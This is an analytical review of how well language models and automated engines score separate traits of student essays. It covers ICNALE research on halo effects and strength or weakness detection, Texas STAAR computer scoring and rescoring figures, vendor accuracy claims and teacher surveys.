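Bannò and colleagues showed how closely a model can match human trait scores without distinguishing between traits. They had three models score the 140 ICNALE essays on ten aspects, using a separate request for each, and then give each essay a holistic score. The table shows rank correlations with reference scores based on the 12 most consistent human raters. "Own" means the correlation uses the scorer's score for that aspect, and "overall" means it uses the scorer's holistic score instead.

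| Scorer | Complexity, own | Complexity, overall | Logicality, own | Logicality, overall | Willingness to communicate, own | Willingness to communicate, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.848 | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.921 | 0.340 | 0.910 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.814 | 0.758 | 0.824 | 0.771 | 0.554 | 0.724 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.738 | 0.769 | 0.764 | 0.457 | 0.754 |
| One human rater | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.696 | 0.750 |

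GPT-4.1's overall score predicts the raters' complexity scores better than its complexity score does. By this measure, a school would do best to use GPT-4.1's overall score for every trait. The same is true of a single human rater, though the differences are smaller. For Llama and Qwen, the overall score is the better predictor only for willingness to communicate.

The human reference scores are part of the reason. Their complexity and holistic scores have a correlation of 0.993. Judging from how closely single raters match the group, the 12-rater averages have a reliability of about 0.94. If each rater's errors on the two scores were unrelated, the correlation should be no higher than about 0.94, even if complexity and overall quality were the same thing. So a rater who liked an essay more than the others did must have tended to raise both scores, which looks like a halo effect.

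GPT-4.1's correlation of 0.340 for willingness to communicate may therefore be less of a failure than it seems. The raters and the model were both told that a student with limited English can show a lot of willingness, yet the reference scores for willingness have a correlation of 0.976 with the holistic scores. It is unclear from these data whether GPT-4.1 separated the two more than the raters did or judged willingness badly.

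### Comparing a student's traits with one another

Bannò and colleagues propose a test that a copied overall score can't pass. It works like this:

1. Standardise the reference scores for each aspect, so that scores on different aspects are comparable. If an essay's score is $s_i$, and the scores for that aspect have a mean of $m_i$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_i$, then $z_i = (s_i - m_i)/\sigma_i$.
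2. Average the student's standardised scores over all the aspects to get $\mu$.
3. Subtract each standardised score from that average: $\Delta_i = \mu - z_i$.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of $\Delta_i$ across all the essays. An aspect counts as a weakness if it is at least that far below the student's average, and as a strength if it is at least that far above.
5. Repeat the first three steps with the model's scores, and check whether its largest gaps are in the same essays.

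Suppose a student has standardised scores of 0.8 for organisation, 0.4 for word choice and −0.9 for conventions. The student's average is 0.1, so conventions is 1.0 below it and organisation is 0.7 above. If the standard deviation of these gaps is 0.8 for each trait, conventions is more than one standard deviation below the average and counts as a weakness, while organisation falls just short of counting as a strength.

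Standardising also removes constant differences in how severely a model scores each trait. In the tests by Kucia and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar harshly. Without standardising, a student with equal human scores for grammar and cohesion would therefore seem to have a grammar problem. But a teacher needs a set of scored essays to calculate the averages, and "weak" then means weak compared with the students who wrote them, so a weakness shared by the whole class, such as bad punctuation, will not stand out.

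To measure success, Bannò and colleagues combine precision $P$, the share of flagged essays that really have the weakness, with recall $R$, the share of real weaknesses that get flagged:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P + R}$$

This version gives more weight to precision, because wrongly flagging a weakness misleads the student. Precision is also adjusted to assume that exactly 10% of essays have each weakness, so that aspects with different numbers of cases can be compared.

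A model that gave every aspect its overall score would show no gaps between them. The best it could do is flag every essay, which gives 10% precision, 100% recall and a result of 12.2 out of 100. GPT-4.1's holistic score, which did so well in the first table, would get 12.2 on every aspect if used this way.

### Results against a single human rater

In this table of $F_{0.5}$ scores, the human figures come from picking one of the 12 raters at random for each essay and averaging over five such draws. None of the ten aspects is organisation. Accuracy, which covers grammar, vocabulary errors and punctuation, is closest to conventions. Logicality is closest to ideas, and complexity overlaps with word choice and sentence fluency. The fluency aspect mostly means writing a lot without fillers such as "I think".

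| Aspect | Weaknesses: GPT-4.1 | Weaknesses: Llama 3.1 | Weaknesses: one human | Strengths: GPT-4.1 | Strengths: Llama 3.1 | Strengths: one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 44.7 | 40.9 | 40.8 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 35.6 |
| Complexity | 49.2 | 34.0 | 30.8 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 41.6 |
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.1 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.8 |
| Fluency | 22.5 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 22.4 | 30.2 |
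| Comprehensibility | 37.7 | 25.6 | 34.1 | 23.7 | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| Logicality | 45.5 | 28.2 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 40.5 | 33.1 |
| Sophistication | 20.5 | 20.2 | 23.8 | 37.7 | 35.7 | 29.5 |
| Purposefulness | 38.2 | 51.4 | 33.3 | 25.7 | 37.6 | 38.2 |
| Willingness to communicate | 16.4 | 20.1 | 32.8 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 32.8 |
| Involvement | 37.8 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 47.7 | 40.2 |
| Average | 33.7 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 34.6 |

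Bannò and colleagues conclude that language models tend to beat a single rater at finding weaknesses, while human raters are better at finding strengths. The averages give this only weak support. On weaknesses, GPT-4.1 is the only model ahead of the human rater, by 2.4 points. On strengths, Llama has the highest average of all. (Qwen averages 28.3 on weaknesses and 31.8 on strengths. The first figure seems to include a copying error for comprehensibility, and correcting it gives about 30.2, still below the human rater.)

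GPT-4.1's lead on weaknesses also depends on a few essays. Twenty-one essays had a weakness in logicality, and GPT-4.1 scored 45.5 on this aspect by flagging three of them and no other essays. Without logicality, its average is 32.4 and the human rater's is 32.2. The human advantage on strengths is a bit more consistent, since the human rater beats all three models on six of the ten aspects. Llama's average is higher mainly because of complexity, where all the models did very well.

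The human rater is slightly better than every model at finding weaknesses in accuracy. This exception is surprising because computers are supposed to be good at finding language errors. The human rater also beats every model at finding weaknesses in willingness to communicate and involvement, the two aspects closest to voice.

Two human raters together average 37.2 on weaknesses and 38.6 on strengths, ahead of every model, and three reach 46.5 and 47.8. The comparison favours the humans because their own scores are part of the reference, making up a quarter of it when three raters are tested. But the models had finer scores. Bannò and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the model gave it, which produces decimals, while the raters could only use half points.

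All the results are somewhat too high because Bannò and colleagues used the cut-off that worked best for each aspect on these same 140 essays. Choosing cut-offs this way also raises the results of a scorer that is only guessing. On logicality, a scorer with random gaps has a 15% chance that the essay with its largest gap is one of the 21, which would give it a result of 20. Bannò and colleagues treat any result above 12.2 as informative, but results below about 20 could easily be luck.

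### What GPT-4.1's flags would mean for students

The published precision and recall figures make it possible to work out how many essays GPT-4.1 flagged for each weakness:

| Aspect | Essays with the weakness | Essays flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| Complexity | 19 | 5 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 27 | 46 | 17 |
| Fluency | 28 | 12 | 5 |
| Comprehensibility | 22 | 11 | 6 |
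| Logicality | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Sophistication | 22 | 29 | 8 |
| Purposefulness | 21 | 21 | 10 |
| Willingness to communicate | 26 | 18 | 5 |
| Involvement | 13 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 218 | 160 | 66 |

About 41% of the model's weakness flags are correct, compared with 16% for flags assigned at random, so its scores contain some information about these students' profiles. But it misses 70% of the weaknesses. It flags grammatical accuracy as a weakness for 46 students, a third of the total, and 29 of them have no particular weakness there. It is no better with strengths, where 80 of its 212 flags are correct.

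The weaknesses may be tiny, however. If two standardised scores have a correlation of $r$, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. For the reference scores, the typical gap between an aspect and the holistic score is therefore only 0.12 standard deviations for complexity and 0.22 for willingness. The gap between an aspect and the student's average over all ten should be similar. The test's threshold is based on the typical gap, so it finds strengths or weaknesses in 93% of the essays even though most of the profiles are nearly flat. A teacher reading one of these essays might not notice anything uneven about it.

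Essays whose trait scores differ more would make a better test. In ICLE++, Li and Ng found a weak correlation (0.34) between organisation and technical quality, so an essay's scores on the two typically differ by about 1.15 standard deviations. Their sample essay on prisons scores 2.5 overall, so a model that repeated that score for every trait would miss both the 4 for vocabulary and the 2 for persuasiveness. A model that can't find the small gaps in ICNALE might still find gaps like these. No published study seems to have tested this on ICLE++ or ASAP++.

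### Correlations among a model's trait scores

A simpler check is whether a model's trait scores correlate more closely with one another than human trait scores do. The results are mixed.

In the German study of 20 stories, Seßler and colleagues found that correlations between traits were at least 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for GPT-4o, both higher than for the teachers. The correlations for the reasoning model o1 were closer to the teachers'. Seßler and colleagues suggest that a model which writes its scores one after another bases each score partly on the earlier ones. That is plausible, but the models' scores averaged more ratings per story than the teachers' did, and this alone would raise the models' correlations relative to the teachers'.

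Low correlations don't prove that a model judges each trait separately, either. Llama 3 and Mixtral had low correlations between traits in the same study, but their scores were very inconsistent from run to run. Random error is therefore a more likely explanation than more independent judgements, which Seßler and colleagues suggest as a possibility.

Sunkavalli made a larger comparison, using Brazilian ENEM essays. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across models, compared with 0.64 for the human scores, so some models separated the competencies less than the human scores did and others more. As Sunkavalli points out, most of the correlation probably reflects real differences between strong and weak writers, so we can't infer much about halo from these figures.

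Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's trait scores on ASAP++ task 1 were more closely linked to its overall scores than the human trait scores were to the human overall scores. This is also only weak evidence that GPT-4o fails to separate the traits. The human trait and overall scores came from different people, while GPT-4o gave both of its own. Two people would differ more than one scorer does with itself, so GPT-4o's scores would be more closely linked even if it separated the traits perfectly.

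Huang and colleagues found partly separate internal patterns for different traits in small base models. On the essay task, the patterns for grammar and relevance of argument were the most distinct, with a similarity of −0.10, where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.39 for grammar and cohesion, and 0.61 for cohesion and vocabulary. Because the essays had only holistic human scores, Huang and colleagues can't tell whether the models' failure to use these patterns separately originates in the models or copies a halo effect in human ratings.

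### Which differences are worth reporting

Differences between traits are harder to measure than the traits themselves, since both scores contain errors. If two traits each have a reliability of $\rho$ and a correlation of $r$ with each other, and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the difference is

$$\rho_{\text{difference}} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

In ICLE++, the two raters settled their disagreements by discussion. If that made the scores about as reliable as the average of their separate scores, each trait has a reliability of roughly 0.83, and the difference between organisation and technical quality has a reliability of about 0.74. The difference between vocabulary and technical quality has a reliability of only about 0.49, because those two traits are more closely correlated (0.66).

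Even with good human scores, telling students that their structure is stronger than their language is much safer than telling them that their vocabulary is stronger than their grammar. A model's scores contain additional errors, so feedback based on them should probably mention only large gaps between clearly different traits.

Several essays by the same student would also help, because a real weakness should show up more than once. *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL Writing Tasks* (Attali and Sinharay, 2015) used this idea to test the e-rater program. It compared how well a student's trait score on one task could be predicted from the same trait's score on another task and from the total score on that other task. If the total had predicted just as well, separate trait scores would have added nothing, but the results supported reporting them. This method requires no human trait scores, though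 consistency alone doesn't make the program's trait scores valid.

Researchers could apply the same test to prompted models, but there seem to be no published results. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (2024), an earlier study from the same group as the ICNALE work, compared GPT-4's trait scores with linguistic features and holistic scores. When GPT-4 gave an essay very different scores on different traits, the researchers checked them only by reading the essay and forming an impression of whether the scores made sense.

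Sunkavalli recommends asking for each trait in a separate request and then checking that the differences between traits can be trusted, as well as the totals. The check is more important than the separate requests, because Bannò and colleagues used separate requests and most of GPT-4.1's flags were still wrong. A teacher can do a rough version of the check by picking the essays with the most uneven model scores, hiding the scores, deciding what each student most needs to practise, and then comparing those decisions with the scores.

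## Trait scoring in state tests and classrooms

Texas uses a computer program to score two traits in most of the essays from its state reading tests, and publishes how well those scores match human scores. There is less evidence on the language-model tools that teachers use in class, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

### How Texas scores essays

STAAR, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness, includes reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 8 and for two high school courses, English I and English II. In 2024, each test had one essay and two short written answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), each of two raters gives an essay up to 3 points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to 2 for conventions. The two raters' points are added together, so the final scores run from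 0 to 6 for development and organisation and from 0 to 4 for conventions.

Organisation has no score of its own, so a well-organised essay with thin ideas can get the same score as a rambling one with good evidence. An essay with a 0 for ideas also gets a 0 for conventions, even if the spelling and punctuation are perfect.

Texas has used its scoring engine since December 2023. Unlike a prompted model such as ChatGPT, the engine is trained on human-scored answers to the same question. Cambium Assessment, which built it, uses measures of spelling, grammar, paragraphing and meaning to fit it to those scores. Its results are therefore little evidence of how well ChatGPT would score the same essays. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that officials say the engine isn't generative AI because it doesn't "learn" from one response to the next.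 This is a poor way to distinguish the two, since a prompted model doesn't normally learn from one essay to the next either.

Cambium describes the process in the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*:

1. The engine scores every essay. It gives an automatic zero on both traits to essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the test materials and a few other kinds. About 10% of essays got such a zero, with no human check.
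2. Human raters score a random tenth of the remaining essays.
3. They also score essays with unusual features, such as many words the engine has not met before, and essays on which the engine is least likely to match a human rater, by its own estimate.
4. Cambium retrains the engine on some of the randomly chosen essays and runs it again on all of them.
5. If an essay has a human score, that score is final.

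Human raters scored 29% of the 3.2 million essays that spring, so about 70% had only a computer's score. By contrast, the engine used for the ACT, an American college admission test, provides one of an essay's two rater scores. It has done so in the international programme since October 2022 and in several American programmes since 2023, according to *CRASE5 for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026).

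With its scoring system, Texas expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 in 2023 (Texas Tribune, 2024). The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year.

### Agreement on ideas and conventions

The randomly chosen essays give the best evidence on the engine, because the human raters didn't see its scores. The table averages Cambium's published figures over the eight essay questions, one for each grade or course. The second row is an estimate of how well a second pair of human raters would match the first pair, based on the agreement between single raters.

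| | Ideas (including organisation) | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| QWK between two single raters | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| QWK between two pairs of raters (estimate) | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| QWK between engine and final human score | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Exact agreement, engine and human score | 54% | 58% |
| More than one point apart | 10% | 9% |

The engine agrees with the human scores about as well as a second pair of raters probably would. Its QWK is lower for conventions than for ideas on all eight questions, but so is the agreement between human raters. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from the human scores and the shorter scale. (Exact agreement is higher for conventions because there are fewer scores to choose from.)

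The engine also scores about as severely as human raters, with an average always within 0.10 standard deviations of theirs on both traits. In the Massachusetts study, by contrast, some prompted models were far less accurate on written expression than on ideas.

The Texas engine has some advantages over the trained systems tested on ASAP, whose QWK was around 0.7 on most traits. Cambium had between 2,500 and 8,000 recent essays per question for retraining and testing, while most ASAP tasks have fewer than 2,000 in total. The Texas scores are also widely spread, which raises QWK. In grade 5, for example, the average score for ideas was 1.7 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 2.0.

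Cambium was evaluating its own product, and about 12% of the essays behind these figures had also been used to train the engine. QWK was just as high on a smaller set of essays not used in training, at 0.83 to 0.88 for conventions and 0.85 to 0.93 for ideas. But that set came mostly from essays on which the two raters had agreed, and such essays are probably easier to score.

The zero rule makes the conventions figures harder to interpret. When the engine and the raters both give an essay a 0 for ideas, they should also agree on a 0 for conventions, even if they would have judged its spelling differently. Leaving out essays with a 0 for ideas would give a better measure of agreement on conventions.

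Texas's scores can't be used to compare conventions and organisation directly. That requires a rubric that scores the traits separately, such as the Florida Department of Education's, which gives up to four points each for purpose and structure, development, and language. In ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015), an older pilot for Australia's national school tests, the testing company reported that its trained engine was equivalent to human markers on all ten traits, including cohesion and punctuation.

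### What the Texas rescoring figures can show

Schools and parents in Texas can ask for a human to rescore a written answer. Requests for the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026, the state raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had given 58% of the original scores and humans 42%.

About a fifth of the rescoring requests led to a higher score, but the share of all scores that are too low may be different, because schools choose which answers to send in and have reason to choose carefully. According to *STAAR and AI*, a guide from ESC Region 13, a regional service centre for Texas schools, a school pays $50 if the score stays the same. If the score goes up in time, the change counts towards the school's official rating. Rescoring raised the ratings of 11 districts and campuses in 2026 (Menchaca, 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to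 see A-F ratings increase*).

*STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all written reading responses. But nobody rescored the answers that schools didn't query, so the true share of wrong scores could be much higher.

Nor does the split of 58% and 42% show that computers make more mistakes than people, because computers score far more answers. In spring 2024, human raters scored about 28% of all written responses in the reading tests. If the share was similar in 2026, humans gave 28% of the original scores but 42% of those that later went up. Raised scores would then be nearly twice as common among answers that humans had scored:

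$$\frac{42/28}{58/72} \approx 1.9$$

This doesn't show that the human raters are worse either, because the state sends them many of the hardest answers to score, and schools may have been more likely to query one kind of score than the other.

A second reading can raise an essay's score even when the first score was not a mistake. In 2024, two trained raters gave the same essay the same score for a trait only 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the question and trait. Ordinary disagreement will therefore raise some scores, especially if schools pick essays whose scores look low. To estimate an error rate, the state would need to have several people rescore a random sample without knowing the first score or who gave it.

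Texas AFT's *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, an article by a teachers' union, reports that roughly 8 in 10 written responses in English II got a zero in the first computer-scored round, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when humans did all the scoring. Officials replied that many students who take the test in the autumn are retaking it after a low score. Because the two rounds had different students, comparing them can't show whether the engine was too harsh. On the random sample of English II essays from spring 2024, the engine scored slightly higher than humans on both traits. This is some evidence that the later version wasn't too harsh, but it doesn't tell us about the first round.

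### CoGrader's claim of 98.3% agreement

CoGrader sells an AI grader that teachers can use for practice essays. In November 2026, the company announced that the grader's scores were within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 responses. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), which carries the press release, gives 99.7% for short answers and 96.0% for essays. About three fifths of the responses must have been short answers, given these figures.

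Short answers in Texas have a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 2. On a 0–2 scale, a grader that gives every answer a 1 is never more than one point away from the official score:

| Official score | Grader's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

On a 0–2 scale, a grader that gave every essay a 1 without reading it would reach 100% agreement within one point, slightly better than CoGrader's 99.7%, but its QWK would be 0. The same applies to a single rater's conventions score, which also runs from 0 to 2. On a 0–1 scale, even a random grader can't miss by more than a point.

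CoGrader's chief executive, Gil Flores, describes agreement within one point as the state's standard for two human raters. For essays, the state uses this measure to decide when an expert must settle a disagreement. But its tests of the scoring engine are stricter and include quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and the difference in average scores.

The exact agreement of 80.4% is more informative. The release compares it with 63% to 75% for two trained raters, but that range is close to the one for essay traits in the state's 2024 data. On short answers in the reading tests, two raters gave the same score 85% of the time on average. A comparison that accounted for the many short answers would make CoGrader look close to a human rater rather than well ahead of one.

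The choice of test responses is a bigger problem. They came from the state's published scoring guides and rater-training materials, and the grader uses the same scoring guides to calibrate its scores. Some of the test responses may therefore have been in the grader's instructions, along with their official scores. Texas also chooses sample responses that clearly represent a score level, so they are probably easier to score than a typical student's work.

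The release gives no separate figures for ideas and conventions. A better test would use new classroom essays with scores from two trained raters and report QWK and average error for each trait.

### AI judges for whole pieces of writing

No More Marking, a British company, sells an assessment service in which judges compare two pieces of writing and choose the better one. The company has used AI judges alongside human ones since 2025. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by two of its directors, reports that the AI judges agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of comparisons of creative writing. Two human judges agree about 85% of the time.

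The figures are encouraging, particularly since earlier experiments also found that models are often better at comparing essays than at scoring them. But guessing would give 50% agreement, and agreement also depends on how different the two pieces are, since almost any judge can tell an excellent story from a very weak one.

Christodoulou and Wheadon add that the AI judges agree with one another more than human judges do, and that their results show children's writing improving with age. They acknowledge that a measure as simple as length could also produce high consistency. The improvement with age doesn't rule this out, because older children also tend to write more. The researchers attribute most of the largest disagreements between AI and human judges to people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

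These results all concern whole pieces. A judge can choose the better story without assessing its organisation and spelling separately, so the results provide no evidence about trait scores.

### What teachers and students say

In Digital Promise's *Automated Essay Scoring in Middle School Writing* (2023), teachers generally gave lower scores than an automated system that rated essays on several dimensions from 1 to 4. The two agreed more on the lowest and highest scores, but in the middle of the scale the system was more likely to give a 3 and the teachers a 2. The teachers' reasons for their scores were also more nuanced than the system's feedback.

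Teachers in a more recent trial preferred a language model's comments to its scores. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 19 teachers in Washington state tried a grading tool called Colleague AI in 33 classrooms. They often liked its written feedback as a first draft, but some complained that the scores didn't follow their rubric. One teacher had set a maximum of 10 points but found that the tool marked some students out of 20. Another said it deducted points for things the rubric didn't mention.

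In a survey that 13 of the teachers answered, 57% found the feedback clear and useful, 24% called it vague or unhelpful, and 18% called it incorrect or misleading. The results are a rough guide to essay scoring at best, because only about 30% of the classes in the survey were English classes and two of the seven authors work for the developer.

Tian and colleagues heard about students' reactions only from teachers. An English teacher said students loved the prospect of quick feedback, because marking their writing usually takes two to three weeks. Another teacher's students couldn't understand why they had received positive comments and a low score. Separate trait scores might help if they showed, for example, that the praise was for ideas and the lost points were for conventions, but wrong scores could add to the confusion.

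Some students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) accepted an AI grader for practice but not for real assignments, and wanted a person to check its grades. The study doesn't appear to have used essays. Staff on the course already checked automated grades during exams, which may have influenced the students' answers.

Giving comments without scores may be better for students even when the scores are accurate. Tian and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Butler and Nisan in which sixth-grade students who received only comments were more motivated and did better than those who received grades, with or without comments. But the comments teachers prefer can still be inaccurate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's comments rarely showed which essays had shuffled sentences.

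For conventions, a tool can also point to specific errors. Pearson's Navvy highlights run-on sentences, sentence fragments and comma errors in students' writing. NCME's *Distilling LLM Error Judgments into Small, Calibrated Models for K–12 Writing Feedback* (2026), an announcement for a talk on 9 December, describes using a large language model to label errors in 4,880 essays and training a smaller, cheaper model on those labels. A second step estimates which errors a teacher would flag in a particular grade. This could address a weakness of conventions scores, which often ignore the student's age. Students can also check a highlighted comma more easily than a score of 2 out of 4, and teachers can see at once when the tool is wrong.
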